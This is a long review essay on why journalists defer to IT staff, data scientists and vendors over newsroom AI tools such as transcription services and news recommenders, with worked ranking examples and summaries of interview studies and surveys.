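# Journalists' delegated trust in technical specialists: why workers defer to system decisions they cannot evaluate, and what this means for oversight

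## Journalists, technical specialists and the meaning of delegated trust

Journalists do much of their work with software that other people chose. They use it to transcribe interviews and read audience figures, and they publish into systems that rank their articles for readers. Delegated trust means accepting someone else's decision about such software without examining it, in the belief that a competent person made it. The phrase is a descriptive label, not an established term. Several interview studies report this pattern under other headings, such as knowledge silos (knowledge that doesn't reach the people elsewhere in an organisation who need it) or intelligibility (how far users understand a system well enough to act on what they know). Most of these studies are small, with between a dozen and thirty interviews each.

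### A transcription tool

Suppose a newspaper reporter records an interview with a hospital employee who wants to stay anonymous. Like everyone on the desk, she uploads the file to an online transcription service that the paper's IT department bought a subscription to. She checks the transcript against the recording, corrects two names and a dosage, and quotes from it accurately, but she has never seen the account's settings.

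Those settings can matter a good deal to the hospital employee. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, in *How secure are journalists' favorite transcription tools*, looked into the four services that came up most often in an informal poll of more than 50 journalists: Descript, Otter.ai, Rev and Trint. All four companies have the technical ability to open the audio that customers upload. Rev trains its AI models on customer data by default, and a customer who objects has to opt out. Otter.ai also trains on recordings. It separates them from account names and email addresses first, but the recordings themselves may still contain sensitive and identifying material. Descript and Trint offered their own two-factor login only to enterprise accounts, although users could get similar protection by signing in through Google. None of the companies published reports on how often governments ask for user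 data. (Vendors rewrite these terms often. The Foundation's account of Otter.ai's policy dates from September 2024 and its account of Trint's from June 2025, so some details have probably moved.)

A tool decision is a choice about which system to use, how to configure it and what it is meant to achieve. An output check is a person's examination of one result, such as a summary or a transcript. The reporter's output check was good, but it could not have revealed whether a vendor was training a model on her source's voice, because that would not change the transcript. Journalists can therefore check outputs carefully while deferring completely on the tool decision. An editor who asks the staff whether they check what the AI produces may get a truthful yes and still know very little about the risk to sources.

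Other faults show up in the output, but each reporter sees only a few signs of them. If the service regularly mishears one regional accent, each reporter corrects a few words and moves on. Somebody has to collect these corrections before they can be used to judge the choice of tool.

The newspaper had alternatives. The Foundation's advice column *Should I be concerned about AI transcription tools* describes using software that runs on the journalist's own device, such as OpenAI's Whisper, for topics too sensitive to hand to a third party. Whisper takes somewhat more technical knowledge to run. The IT department may have considered it and rejected it for good reasons, or may never have thought about confidential sources at all. The reporter doesn't know which, and her not knowing is what matters for the definition.

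Some newsrooms divide responsibility in the same way. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) reports from its interviews that individuals were responsible for the outputs they produced with AI, while the managers who introduced a system were responsible for its deployment. This division seems sensible, but it probably also means that nobody expects reporters to ask about the system's settings.

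### The people and the systems

Reporters gather and write the news, and editors decide what to pursue and what to publish. Technical specialists choose, build or maintain the systems they work with. Data scientists develop and tune models, engineers build and connect the software, product managers decide what a digital tool should do, and IT and security staff buy, install and protect it. Legal staff review contracts and the handling of personal data. Larger newsrooms now also have managers whose job is AI adoption. *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026) drew on interviews with four of these managers, at Norway's four largest news organisations by digital readership, because their plans and the journalists' practice could differ.

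Few people in newsrooms have a background in both journalism and technology. *It Might be Technically Impressive, But It's Practically Useless to us* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 survey of more than 2,700 newsroom employees in 130 countries. Only 5% had degrees in technology-related fields, and only 9% of the technologists had a degree in journalism or communications. The figures are old, and recruitment has changed since.

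Specialists in turn rely on vendors, the outside companies that supply a system or the model beneath it. *Artificial Intelligence in the News* (2024), a Columbia Journalism Review report by Felix Simon with 134 interviews at 35 news organisations in the US, the UK and Germany, treats the industry's dependence on technology companies as a neglected problem. This dependence matters for delegated trust because it makes the specialists laypeople too, since the IT department that picked the transcription service cannot see inside it either.

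These systems arrived over roughly two decades. Audience metrics, which count what readers click and how long they stay, came early, and even those built in-house tend to depend on another company's product. A journalist at the Dutch daily de Volkskrant said that a large team built the paper's own tracker, LOOKER, but that it ultimately relies on data systems such as Google Analytics. News recommenders, which rank or select articles for each reader, automated part of the work of choosing what goes on the front page. Transcription tools took over a chore that most reporters disliked. Language models, which generate text and which journalists use to summarise, translate and draft, spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. *On Controlled Change* (2025), a study with 13 interviews in Dutch media, reports that these models raised alarm about journalists' professional authority as well as about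 fact-checking.

As newsroom technology changed, journalists could no longer expect to master every tool themselves. Xiao and colleagues interviewed 17 journalists, six AI technologists and three data annotators at five leading Chinese news organisations. Senior managers recalled that their newsrooms used to want journalists to learn new technology themselves, as they had with data visualisation. For virtual reality, they hired outside firms on contracts that generally covered a single piece of news and lasted no more than three months. AI fitted neither arrangement. Nine of the 17 journalists said its complexity exceeded their skills, and one manager said that almost every process now involved it. The researchers chose organisations known for advanced use of AI, in a country whose government presses the news industry to innovate, so the shift has probably gone further there than in a typical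 newsroom.

Reporters can bypass technical specialists, since anyone with a browser can open a chatbot. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* also records staff using personal or public AI tools outside the approved systems. A reporter who does this chooses a tool without the IT department, usually without examining its settings, and trusts the vendor directly.

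### Why dependence on experts is ordinary

Journalists are not unusual in this. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig considered the many things he believed without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, and asked whether such beliefs are irrational. He argued that a layperson with no evidence for a claim can still have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. Usually these are reasons to think the expert carried out the inquiry that would produce the evidence. Hardwig holds that they make the layperson's belief in the claim rational, even if the layperson has not done the inquiry, could not do it, cannot assess the expert's evidence and might not understand it.

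B's reasons, however, are about A, and in Hardwig's view learning about A does not strengthen the case for p itself. A chain of such appeals is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. Hardwig anticipated the objection that a reliable expert's word is itself evidence for p, and replied that most of his argument still holds as long as B's reasons depend on A's.

Hardwig's main argument is that requiring a rational person to hold the evidence for every belief would be absurd. People would become less rational as their society learned more, because each of them could check a smaller share of what was known. Someone who insisted on intellectual independence on every subject would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Experts also depend on others within their own fields. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number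 in it came about.

Put the IT department in A's place and the reporter in B's, and her trust looks reasonable. The formula also shows where it can break. Her belief that the tool is safe rests on the assumption that somebody did the relevant inquiry. If the IT department compared prices and login security, and nobody looked at whether the vendor trains on uploads, then nobody in the building holds the evidence that she supposes to exist. Hardwig lets B check on A by asking a further expert, which extends the dependence and does not end it. He also accepts that B may refuse to defer when A has a stake in the answer, is acting in bad faith or is covering for colleagues. Such objections count for more coming from a layperson than from a peer, who can test the argument itself. They apply fairly directly to a vendor's assurances about its own product. (Philosophers have since proposed tests by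 which a novice might choose between experts.)

Hardwig also limits his argument at the outset to propositions for which there is evidence. That covers whether a service trains on uploaded audio, but much less clearly whether faster transcripts justify some added risk to sources. Choosing a tool normally involves both kinds of question. Deferring to an engineer on encryption does not by itself give a reporter a reason to defer on what the newspaper owes its sources.

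Hardwig was concerned with when deference is justified, while the sociologist Anthony Giddens, in *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), was more interested in why people defer so routinely. He uses "expert system" to mean a body of technical or professional expertise that organises large parts of daily life, not a computer program. For example, Giddens climbs the stairs of his house without fear although he knows very little about how the architect and the builder worked. He defines trust as confidence in a person or system that rests on faith, either in someone's character or in the correctness of technical knowledge that one does not possess. Experience that such systems mostly work supports this faith, as does the existence of regulators. He thinks schooling also helps, because students learn to respect technical knowledge well before they learn how it can fail.

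People usually deal with an expert system through its representatives, at what Giddens calls access points, and the representatives' manner does much to reassure them. He suggests that an aircraft crew's studied calm probably reassures passengers as much as the safety statistics do. Professionals also keep much of their work out of sight, including mistakes and luck. In a newsroom, the access point might be the colleague on the IT desk who resets passwords and politely answers questions about the transcription service. Years of good experience with that colleague are evidence of the colleague's reliability, but they provide very little evidence about how long a transcription company on another continent keeps an audio file.

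Giddens adds that daily life largely forces this kind of trust on people, since they can seldom opt out. After bad experiences, some withdraw where they can, and others carry on in what he calls "resigned cynicism". His idea of trust therefore includes much reliance by people who have no alternative. For oversight, it seems better to distinguish people who believe in the specialist from those who have given up.

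### Four reasons for not questioning a system

An observer watching the reporter upload her file cannot tell why she asks no questions about it. At least four states of mind would lead her to act in much the same way, and they call for different remedies.

| | What the worker thinks | In the transcription case | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delegated trust | Someone competent has dealt with this | Assumes the IT department examined the settings | A way to see what the specialists examined and what they left out |
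| Automation bias | The system's output outweighs the other evidence | Leaves "fifteen" in a quotation although the recording has "fifty" | A better output check, such as listening before reading |
| Resignation | This may be a bad decision, but I have no say | Worries about the source's voice and uploads it anyway | A say in the decision, or authority to refuse the tool |
| Indifference | This has nothing to do with my work | Has never wondered where the audio goes | A concrete account of what the decision does to the work |

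Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when other available evidence shows that the output is wrong. It is a failure of the output check, and even a reporter who chose and configured the tool herself can fall into it. Delegated trust, resignation and indifference instead concern the tool decision, so a reporter in any of these states may still check outputs very well.

The wrong remedy can have no effect or do harm. Training in how the software works might make indifferent journalists interested, but resigned journalists may already understand it well, and a course will only confirm to them that management has misread the problem. Giving journalists a seat on the committee that buys software helps those who are resigned, but it does little for those who trust the specialists, since they will tend to vote as the specialists advise.

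The interview studies seem to include examples of all three attitudes to tool decisions. For *The Impact of Knowledge Silos on Responsible AI Practices in Journalism* (2024), Dodds, Vandendaele and colleagues interviewed 14 editors, managers and journalists at four Dutch news organisations. An editor at de Telegraaf found it hard to explain the machine learning tools in use there and pointed to an IT colleague: "He knows about numbers." That looks like delegated trust. In the Chinese study, one journalist, J14, used generative AI to organise ideas for articles but doubted that writing news required any understanding of machine learning, which felt distant from daily work. This is close to indifference. Another journalist, J13, complained that technology companies had never given adequate explanations in years of collaboration. Xiao and colleagues also found that journalists in these newsrooms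 had no part in designing the AI tools. J13's position resembles resignation, but J13 also joined the researchers' workshops on improving matters, so may not have been fully resigned.

People can hold several of these attitudes at once. One of the Dutch interviewees suspected that the AI tools were not very transparent but delegated trust to the law, relying on an unnamed "European legislation" to keep the tools legitimate. Short quotations also leave motives uncertain. An editor who says that a colleague knows more may sincerely trust the colleague, or may just want to get past a researcher's awkward question.

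Not everyone defers. The local journalists in *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can* (2026) distrusted AI tools because they found them unreliable, opaque and hard to control, and this kept them from using AI to work with data. They could avoid it because that use was optional. A reporter whose newspaper runs a recommender cannot opt out, since the software will rank her article whether or not she trusts it.

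A journalist who does not know how a system works could be in any of the four states. Jones, Jones and Luger, in *AI 'Everywhere and Nowhere'* (2022), interviewed fourteen journalists for a study of the BBC and found that they relied on guesswork and imagination where they lacked an accurate idea of the technology. A journalist who guesses may trust the engineers, may have stopped caring, or may have asked once and got no useful answer. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to ask what the journalist believes the specialists examined, and what the journalist would do if it turned out the specialists had not examined it.

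## How technical teams and vendors settle editorial questions

Unlike a transcription service, which few people would call an editorial system, a news recommender does work that used to belong to an editor, who chose the lead story and could answer for the choice. The recommender's rankings depend on earlier choices. Many of these look technical, and technical specialists often make them. A journalist who leaves the recommender to the data team therefore also lets that team make several decisions about the purpose of news.

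### From an editorial aim to a ranking

Suppose a regional newspaper wants its front page to show readers the stories that matter to them. Software cannot optimise for that directly, so somebody has to choose a measurable target. Each possible target defines what matters differently: the chance that a reader clicks on an article, the time the reader spends on it, or whether the reader subscribes afterwards.

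The team then needs data for predicting the target. Clicks are convenient because the website already logs them, whereas nobody logs whether an article helped a reader decide how to vote. The logs also reflect earlier editorial decisions, since a story that editors gave little prominence on the old front page will have attracted few clicks, however good it was.

Most publishers care about more than one thing, so the team combines several measures and gives each a weight. The software adds them up, sorts the articles by score and puts the highest at the top. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which every measure runs from 0 to 1:

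score = 0.6 × predicted clicks + 0.3 × recency + 0.1 × editor's importance

| | Predicted clicks | Recency | Editor's importance | Score with weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Score with weights 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Council investigation | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Celebrity item | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.47 |

With the first set of weights, the investigation scores 0.12 for clicks, 0.27 for recency and 0.10 for importance, for a total of 0.49. The celebrity item scores 0.48, 0.27 and 0.01, for a total of 0.76, so it ranks first. The second set of weights reverses the order, although neither article has changed.

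The two articles are equally recent, so recency doesn't affect which ranks higher. Compared with the investigation, the celebrity item gains 0.6 times the click weight and loses 0.9 times the importance weight, so it ranks higher whenever clicks weigh more than one and a half times as much as importance. In the first set of weights, they weigh six times as much. The editor has already given the investigation the highest possible rating, and cutting the celebrity item's rating to zero would lower its score only to 0.75, still above the investigation's. She can still rate every article's importance, but no rating she enters will put the investigation first.

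Changing the target can have the same effect. Suppose the team replaces predicted clicks with the predicted share of readers who finish the article. If that share is 0.7 for the investigation and 0.3 for the celebrity item, the investigation now ranks first under the original weights, by 0.79 to 0.46, and someone who audited only the weights would miss the change.

A data scientist can test whether predicted clicks match real ones, but no such test can establish whether clicks should count six times as much as an editor's judgment. Hardwig's argument for deferring to experts does not clearly cover that kind of question.

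Real recommenders are usually more complicated than this formula. Many use collaborative filtering, which offers a reader the articles that people with similar reading histories have read. Such a system has no field for an article's importance unless somebody adds one, and its equivalent of the weights may be inside a trained model. The newspaper still makes the same sorts of choices, but they are harder to find.

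### A Danish publisher whose editors noticed late

Schjøtt Hansen and Hartley (2021), in *Designing What's News*, followed one of these projects at a large Danish regional news organisation, which they call MedieHuset. They did most of their fieldwork between May 2019 and September 2020, sitting in on meetings and workshops and spending full days at the developers' office until the pandemic moved everything online. They also held eight in-depth interviews with the main people involved.

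The idea for the project came from the editorial side, as a way to improve the organisation's service to democracy, but the participants in the first workshop came mainly from IT development and data analysis. They drew the system they had in mind on large sheets of paper, and the drawing included no editors or journalists. When the researchers asked about this, someone stuck a yellow note labelled "journalist" in the corner. Two editors represented editorial judgment on the project. After discussing several times whether to involve local editors and journalists, the team decided to wait until it had something finished to show them.

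Data scientists in the marketing department chose the input data. They used what the company's systems, such as Google Analytics and Tealium, already held, mainly past clicks and time spent on a page. One of them, called Chris in the study, described the choice as "a little off the shelf". Availability seems to have counted for more than any view about news, and the editors on the project rarely questioned the choice.

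The editors became concerned later in the design process, before the system had begun choosing news for individual readers. Until then, an editor had given each article a value from one to six that determined its place on the site, and anyone in the building could look at the page. A personalised site has no common page. The chief editor wondered how the staff would relate to the flow of news "if we cannot see what anyone is seeing". The editors realised that they would have no way to monitor or control the recommendations in their daily work.

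They then tried to restore some editorial control. The old site was mostly chronological, so stale stories moved down the page, but the new algorithm might recommend them indefinitely. An editor, Carl, wanted journalists to give each article a "lifetime" in hours. Chris proposed calculating it from reader traffic, and worried that journalists would exaggerate the lifetimes to get more views. Carl thought that under Chris's method, a story about a traffic jam would still be recommended after the jam had cleared. Carl also suggested a filter to make half of the content local. The editors planned to fill the top positions by hand, and said they would have to turn the algorithm off in a crisis like COVID-19.

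So these editors did not defer on everything. They let the choice of data pass and objected once they could picture what it would do to the front page. By then their objections had to take the form of fixed numbers added to a design that already existed. A rule that half the content must be local controls the amount of local news, but a council investigation and a report on a school fair satisfy it equally well. (The study covers the design phase at one company, so it cannot show whether the filters worked on real readers.)

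### What data workers took journalism to be

Hartley continued this line of research at Ekstra Bladet, a national tabloid. For *The Algorithmic Gut Feeling* (2024), Hartley and Bonde Thylstrup spent more than 350 hours with its development department between February and November 2022. They also interviewed eight developers, project managers and annotators (people who label articles by hand to train a model to recognise topics). A research foundation partly funded the tabloid's AI development project, which the researchers regard as an extreme case and the most comprehensive in Danish news.

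The data workers took journalism seriously and spent many meetings trying to define it, but they ended up with versions of it that their models could use. Ethics came to mean unbiased data and fair, accurate models. The researchers did not see the usual concerns of press ethics, such as the treatment of sources, come up in these discussions. Relevance came to mean a good match with what a user had read before. The "right mix" of stories, which tabloid editors judge by feel, became limits on the percentage of sport and crime.

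Even the list of topics involved editorial choices. The team began with a taxonomy that the advertising industry uses to classify websites, merged it with one from a news industry body and added its own categories. It then deleted some small categories, including one for beekeepers, after a developer had consulted the marketing department. When the project manager asked whether the reasons were editorial or commercial, a data scientist answered that they were mostly pragmatic. The system cannot easily count articles in a deleted category or guarantee them a share of the page. This probably matters little for beekeeping, but the same pragmatic reasoning would apply to any small beat.

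The two in-house annotators also had to decide which articles were "news". They agreed that it would help to know how a journalist would define it, but one said they "just never did" ask, perhaps because the journalists sat on another floor. They decided to count an article as news if it reported that a case had taken a new turn. An investigation that opens a case would fit this definition rather awkwardly.

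The researchers also never saw a journalist come to the development floor to ask about the work. They were there two or three times a week, so they could have missed a visit, but they also found that marketing was more involved than the editorial department. In *You Are Also Part of Baking the Cake*, a NordMedia Network interview about her 2026 book on personalisation, Hartley recalls that she expected to observe journalists when she started her fieldwork in 2019. She hardly met any, because the development was happening in other parts of the organisations.

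Making rules explicit can also improve editorial thinking, since an editor's gut feeling, like an algorithm, is not easy to inspect. Ekstra Bladet told its developers that the recommender must not promote "sex and relationship" content, even though the paper published it. One data scientist who had to turn this policy into code found it inconsistent, because they thought a paper should stand by whatever it prints. That is a reasonable editorial question to raise.

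Hartley co-wrote both of these studies, and both look for ways that editors influence data workers, so they should probably count for somewhat less than two independent findings.

### Steering groups and bridging staff

*Bridging the Tech-Editorial Gap* (2023) compares how two Scandinavian news organisations developed and introduced recommenders. It uses field theory, a sociological approach to how groups with different skills and kinds of status compete within an occupation. Developers and data scientists held a powerful position in both organisations. Their focus on measurable performance clashed with journalists' assumptions about good work, which delayed the technology.

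Two arrangements helped to balance technical, commercial and editorial concerns: steering groups, which are committees that direct projects, and bridging employees, who can deal with both the newsroom and the developers. Ekstra Bladet's project manager had a similar role to the bridging employees, passing editorial goals to the modelling team and often evaluating the test results. Journalists and data scientists at the two Scandinavian organisations still lacked sustained collaboration, and the article suggests that shared long-term business objectives might bring them together.

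A steering group would understandably leave much unsettled, because it can agree on an aim and perhaps on the main weights but is unlikely to be present when somebody deletes a topic category. Bridging staff are present more often, but journalists and data scientists may end up delegating trust to them too. The journalists would then assume that these staff have represented them, and the data scientists would assume that they have described journalism correctly. If the bridging staff are wrong, neither group is well placed to notice.

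The delays are evidence that journalists don't just defer. *When Worlds Collide*, a 2023 study with 32 interviews at ten news organisations in the Netherlands and Switzerland, was also about tensions between journalistic, commercial and technical ways of thinking in recommender projects. Open conflict seems common in these projects too, at least among the people who take part in them.

### Editors' rules and engineers' scores

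Editors have a larger role in the most recent evidence than in the Danish fieldwork. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues, 2026), presented in September 2026, draws on interviews with 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine organisations, including the BBC, the Los Angeles Times, Der Spiegel, Schibsted and JP/Politiken, which owns Ekstra Bladet. Seven of the nine personalised some of what they offered. An engineer at one of the other two said it had dropped personalised news after six months because personalisation went against its ethos.

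Editors were central to shaping the recommender in every organisation except the two news aggregators. They did this largely through business rules, fixed instructions that limit what the system may show, such as a rule that makes weather stories expire. One interviewee said the team had written its rules with the editors. Another described a recommender that linked an article about arson at a New York synagogue to one about Holocaust Memorial Day. The editors told the team the pairing might be inappropriate.

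The interviews lasted only 22 to 56 minutes, and all were with technical and product staff, some of whom the researchers already knew through their network. Editors at the same organisations might describe editorial control differently. Still, nine organisations provide better evidence than one, and practice may well have improved since MedieHuset began its project.

Business rules let editors control the cases they anticipate. If editors in the worked example add a rule that no celebrity item may appear in the top three, the investigation moves up. But a viral recipe with the same numbers as the celebrity item would still rank above the investigation, because there is no rule about recipes. The target and the weights still determine the order of everything the rules don't cover.

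Several of the engineers' remarks are consistent with this. One product specialist wanted recommendations that kept people on the platform, but the team could only optimise for relatively short-term results such as clicks and plays. At the same organisation, separate teams had different ways of writing similar rules against recommending political programmes. An engineer elsewhere pointed out that a "most read" list covering the past 24 hours will still put yesterday's favourite on top at four in the afternoon. The length of that window, a seemingly trivial setting, changes which story readers see first.

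Engineers also had a limited grasp of their own systems, so journalists at many of the nine organisations would be wrong to assume that the data team knows exactly what the recommender is doing. None of the organisations reported using formal explainability methods, which estimate why a model produced a given result. Engineers mostly looked for faults by hand, for example by picking a few users and checking what the model offered them. One product specialist doubted that the team had any method for catching everything that could go wrong. Three organisations had internal dashboards showing editors how the recommender behaved, and one interviewee could use such a dashboard to show colleagues that the system was not doing what they had asked.

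One interviewee's organisation added some business rules to an "out of the box" recommender that ranked articles by their content.

### Why the specialists defer to vendors

Simon's Columbia Journalism Review report is the largest interview study of why publishers buy such products. It is becoming dated, because Simon held most of the interviews between July 2021 and December 2022, largely before ChatGPT affected newsrooms. It also did not include local news organisations.

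Publishers told Simon that they bought from platform companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft mainly because the alternatives cost too much. Training large models takes computing power and data that few publishers have, and newspapers cannot match what technology companies pay engineers. The platforms' products were also convenient, reliable and easy to scale up. Larger publishers built some of their own tools, while smaller ones mostly bought theirs ready-made. Many interviewees had misgivings, but others had none, including a British executive who asked why a news organisation should not use the best technology on the market.

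Publishers could not inspect the suppliers' models. A German data journalist said that when the broadcaster sends an image to Google's recognition service, nobody there knows what the model learned from or what biases it has, although the answer may affect the story. Simon found that news organisations had to choose between trusting the supplier completely and running laborious tests by hand. Such tests can reveal that a tool misses things it should find, but they are much less useful for working out why, or what else it misses.

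Publishers also had little power to change what they bought. The vendor sets the price and terms of use, decides how far customers may adapt the product, and can withdraw it. Graphiq, for example, supplied interactive graphics to the Associated Press, the Los Angeles Times and other news organisations until Amazon bought the company in 2017 and ended the service for newsrooms. Switching suppliers is expensive, which a German IT manager found troubling but did not expect to avoid.

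In-house specialists therefore defer too, however much they know about machine learning in general. They are also often short of time and colleagues. One data scientist whom Kareem and colleagues interviewed worked in a team of four, all generalists. Some specialists sincerely trust the vendor's engineers, while others, like the German IT manager, sound more resigned. In both cases, a reporter who trusts the data team ends up trusting the vendor.

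Building a system in-house reduces this dependence but does not end it, as with de Volkskrant's audience tracker. Ekstra Bladet's team adapted language models that others had trained. A British IT manager told Simon that even when the organisation built its own versions, the technology giants were "always in there somewhere".

Newer evidence suggests that dependence on vendors has continued and probably grown. In a Reuters Institute survey published in November 2025, 57% of UK journalists said their main outlet used only third-party AI tools, and 9% said it used only tools developed in-house. A tool with the newspaper's name on it can run on a vendor's model, and journalists may not always know this, so the true share of newsrooms that do without vendors is likely below 9%.

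The kind of dependence is also changing. Publishers in Simon's interviews used the platforms' AI mostly for business and distribution. A working group report from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI, 2026) says that interviews with news workers now point to growing dependence in the production of news. The same report finds that few newsroom policies make clear when staff may rely on third-party tools, so a reporter who wanted to check would often find no guidance. *FAccT-Checked* (2026) also concludes that AI is moving decisions towards platforms and vendors, but it is a review and mostly restates earlier findings.

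Vendors are also becoming more involved in homepage design. Newsweek announced an AI-powered homepage in December 2025, to be built with Google Cloud, according to Digiday's *How publishers from Dow Jones and Business Insider to People Inc. are approaching AI in 2026*. Newsweek plans to customise it for every visitor, including those who have not logged in. If it works as planned, Newsweek's editors will face the same difficulty as MedieHuset's, with an outside company involved in the design.

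Newsrooms with less money depend more on outside technology. For *Platformisation, Power, and AI Governance in the Newsroom*, Elsheikh and Jackson (2026) interviewed six journalists, editors and technical staff at the Egyptian news organisation Al-Masry Al-Youm in October 2025. "Almost everything we use comes from outside," a technical lead said. The newsroom had begun working formally with generative AI through a programme that Google's news initiative ran with the consultancy FT Strategies. Some of its data tools failed on Arabic text, so the data team translated material into English and back, which doubled the work.

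Al-Masry Al-Youm still made some of the decisions itself. It checked the output of its data models by hand and punished misuse of AI by docking three days' pay. It also built a chatbot that searches its archive and kept paying for it after the pilot ended. The staff chose which questions the chatbot would refuse, including ones with false political premises, and described those limits as editorial rather than technical decisions.

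## What journalists know about the systems they use

The staff at Al-Masry Al-Youm could set limits for their chatbot because they had built it and knew what it did. Journalists who work with other people's software usually know much less. Some don't know a system is in use, and others misjudge what it can do. A few understand the technology quite well but still can't get the information they need to judge a system, because a vendor keeps it secret or nobody has collected it. Any of them may leave the decision to a specialist.

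Bronwyn Jones, Rhianne Jones and Ewa Luger, who spent three years studying this problem at the BBC, judge a system's intelligibility by whether people understand it well enough to act, in their chapter of *Challenges and Developments in Public Service Journalism*. By that standard, an office transcription service is not intelligible to a reporter who can explain how a neural network learns but cannot tell whether the service is safe for a confidential interview. A colleague who knows only that the audio goes to an outside company, which trains on it unless someone opts out, understands enough to keep a sensitive recording off the service.

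### Fourteen journalists at the BBC

*AI 'Everywhere and Nowhere'*, a 2022 study by Jones and colleagues, drew on fourteen interviews and an analysis of documents. AI was already common in BBC news production. Another chapter of the same book, which draws on the study, mentions in-house tools for transcription, translation and voice services, and outside products such as Chartbeat, which measures audiences. The journalists speculated that AI was all around them but could not point to examples of it in the tools they used.

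The researchers' chapter, which draws on these interviews and on later work, gives several reasons why BBC journalists stayed out of decisions about AI. Journalists had the editorial knowledge that the technologists needed, but they seemed too uncertain and too poorly informed to offer it. The BBC also did not regularly include most editorial staff in discussions about new technology. It ran working groups, forums and mailing lists on AI, but few journalists and editors took part. Lack of time probably contributed, because attitudes changed when the researchers gave journalists some time to discuss the subject.

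Trust in the specialists is much less prominent in this account. Some journalists felt underconfident and disenfranchised, and wanted to understand more. That sounds closer to resignation than to delegated trust, although someone can feel shut out of a decision and still believe the right colleagues are making it.

The study came out in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its interviews predate the spread of generative AI. Chatbots are easy to recognise as AI, so failing to notice it may be less of a problem now. The BBC is also richer and more technically advanced than most news organisations, and it employed two of the study's three researchers when they wrote it.

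The interviews were part of a longer programme of action research, in which researchers try to change a workplace as well as study it. Between 2020 and 2023, the team held nine workshops of one to two hours. In three of these, groups of six to ten BBC journalists discussed the ethical and professional consequences of present and future uses of AI in news. *Making news work* (Jones and Jones, 2024) describes designing plausible futures and visual props with the journalists to make the discussion concrete.

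The resulting paper, *Action research at the BBC*, appeared in January 2025. According to The Journalist's Resource's *AI in the newsroom*, the paper describes most journalists as "users" of ready-made tools who end up as "observers" of AI in their industry. AI seemed invisible and abstract to them, which could lead them to disengage. The workshops had some effect. The chapter says that journalists only changed their minds about whether they could influence the technology when someone brought them together with a purpose and enough time.

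This is encouraging, but the people who ran the workshops also judged the results, and feeling more influential in a workshop is not the same as influencing which tool the BBC buys. The 2025 paper comes from the same research programme as the 2022 study and seems to draw on the same interviews, so it does not independently confirm the earlier study.

### Systems that journalists do not notice

Fourteen interviews cannot show how common it is to overlook AI. For the Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*, Thurman, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Fletcher surveyed a broadly representative sample of 1,004 UK journalists between August and November 2024. They first asked how often respondents personally worked with AI in their journalistic tasks, and then how often they used it for each of 31 listed tasks, such as transcription and story research.

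When shown a list of tasks, 56% of journalists reported using AI at least once a week, 27% reported using it less often, and 16% said they had never used it. The general question produced lower figures. The survey's breakdown by gender, which appears to rest on that question, puts weekly use at 36% for men and 30% for women. If so, roughly a fifth of UK journalists used AI every week but reported it only when asked about specific tasks. The researchers think the list helped people remember. Some respondents probably also did not count transcription or grammar checking as AI, and the survey's definition was broad enough to include rule-based automation.

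Journalists are probably even less likely to notice systems that run in other parts of the organisation. The survey also asked what their main news outlet used AI for, apart from their own use. Transcription and captioning came first, at 34%, followed by translation at 17% and grammar checking at 16%. Personalised recommendations ranked lower, so at most 16% of journalists said their outlet used AI to recommend content. Many outlets don't, and the survey cannot separate those from outlets where the journalist didn't know. The answers about integration have the same problem, because journalists could only report what they had noticed. In those answers, 60% reported at least some AI in their newsroom, and nearly all of these described it as limited.

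The survey is now two years old, and AI use has very likely grown since. *The use of artificial intelligence in journalism* (2026), a report from the NCTJ, a UK journalism training body, drew on contributions from 14 journalists and editors. All of them used AI, but the group is too small to show how common AI use is among journalists.

Sometimes the organisation itself struggles to keep track of its AI tools. The BBC has monitored its internal and third-party AI tools since 2022, but Jones, Jones and Luger note that companies such as Microsoft and Google now build generative AI into the office software they already sell to the BBC, which makes auditing harder. An update to a word processor can give a reporter an AI tool that nobody at the newspaper chose. The reporter might reasonably assume that somebody decided to adopt it, when there may have been no such decision to defer to.

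Failing to notice that a tool uses AI is probably the easiest of these problems to fix, because an organisation can label its tools. In a case study of the Financial Times, Simon (2025) reports that the newspaper marks AI use inside its tools and reinforces this with training. The evidence comes from 13 interviews with 12 senior managers, who know what the labels are for, so it would be useful to know how many reporters read them.

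### Misjudging what AI can do

A journalist who knows that AI is in use may still misunderstand it. For *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can*, Besjon Cifliku and Hendrik Heuer interviewed 21 local journalists in Germany. They recruited from local and regional newspapers within 100 kilometres of their institute in the west of the country, looking for people who covered hard news, such as politics, health and economics. During the interviews, they showed the journalists videos of two research prototypes that automated work with online data.

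The journalists used AI mainly for help with text and rarely for data. Cifliku and Heuer conclude that they had limited awareness of what AI could do and were missing out on much of its potential. The title of the study suggests the opposite mistake, of expecting too much. Both seem possible in the same person. Someone might trust a chatbot to get a fact right, which it may not, and never think of asking an AI tool to sort through ten years of council spending, which it could probably do. (The journalists were willing to use AI for processing data, but they said so in an interview that included a demonstration of how useful it might be.)

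Both mistakes can lead to deference, because a journalist who overestimates a system sees little reason to question the decision to use it, and one who underestimates it won't think to ask for a better one. A reporter can check a summary by reading the original article, but a reporter who could not have done a statistical analysis by hand has no obvious way to verify an AI tool's figures. This kind of dependence is older than AI. Cifliku and Heuer cite earlier research in which journalists often received data already polished by press offices or academics, and rarely evaluated the statistics themselves.

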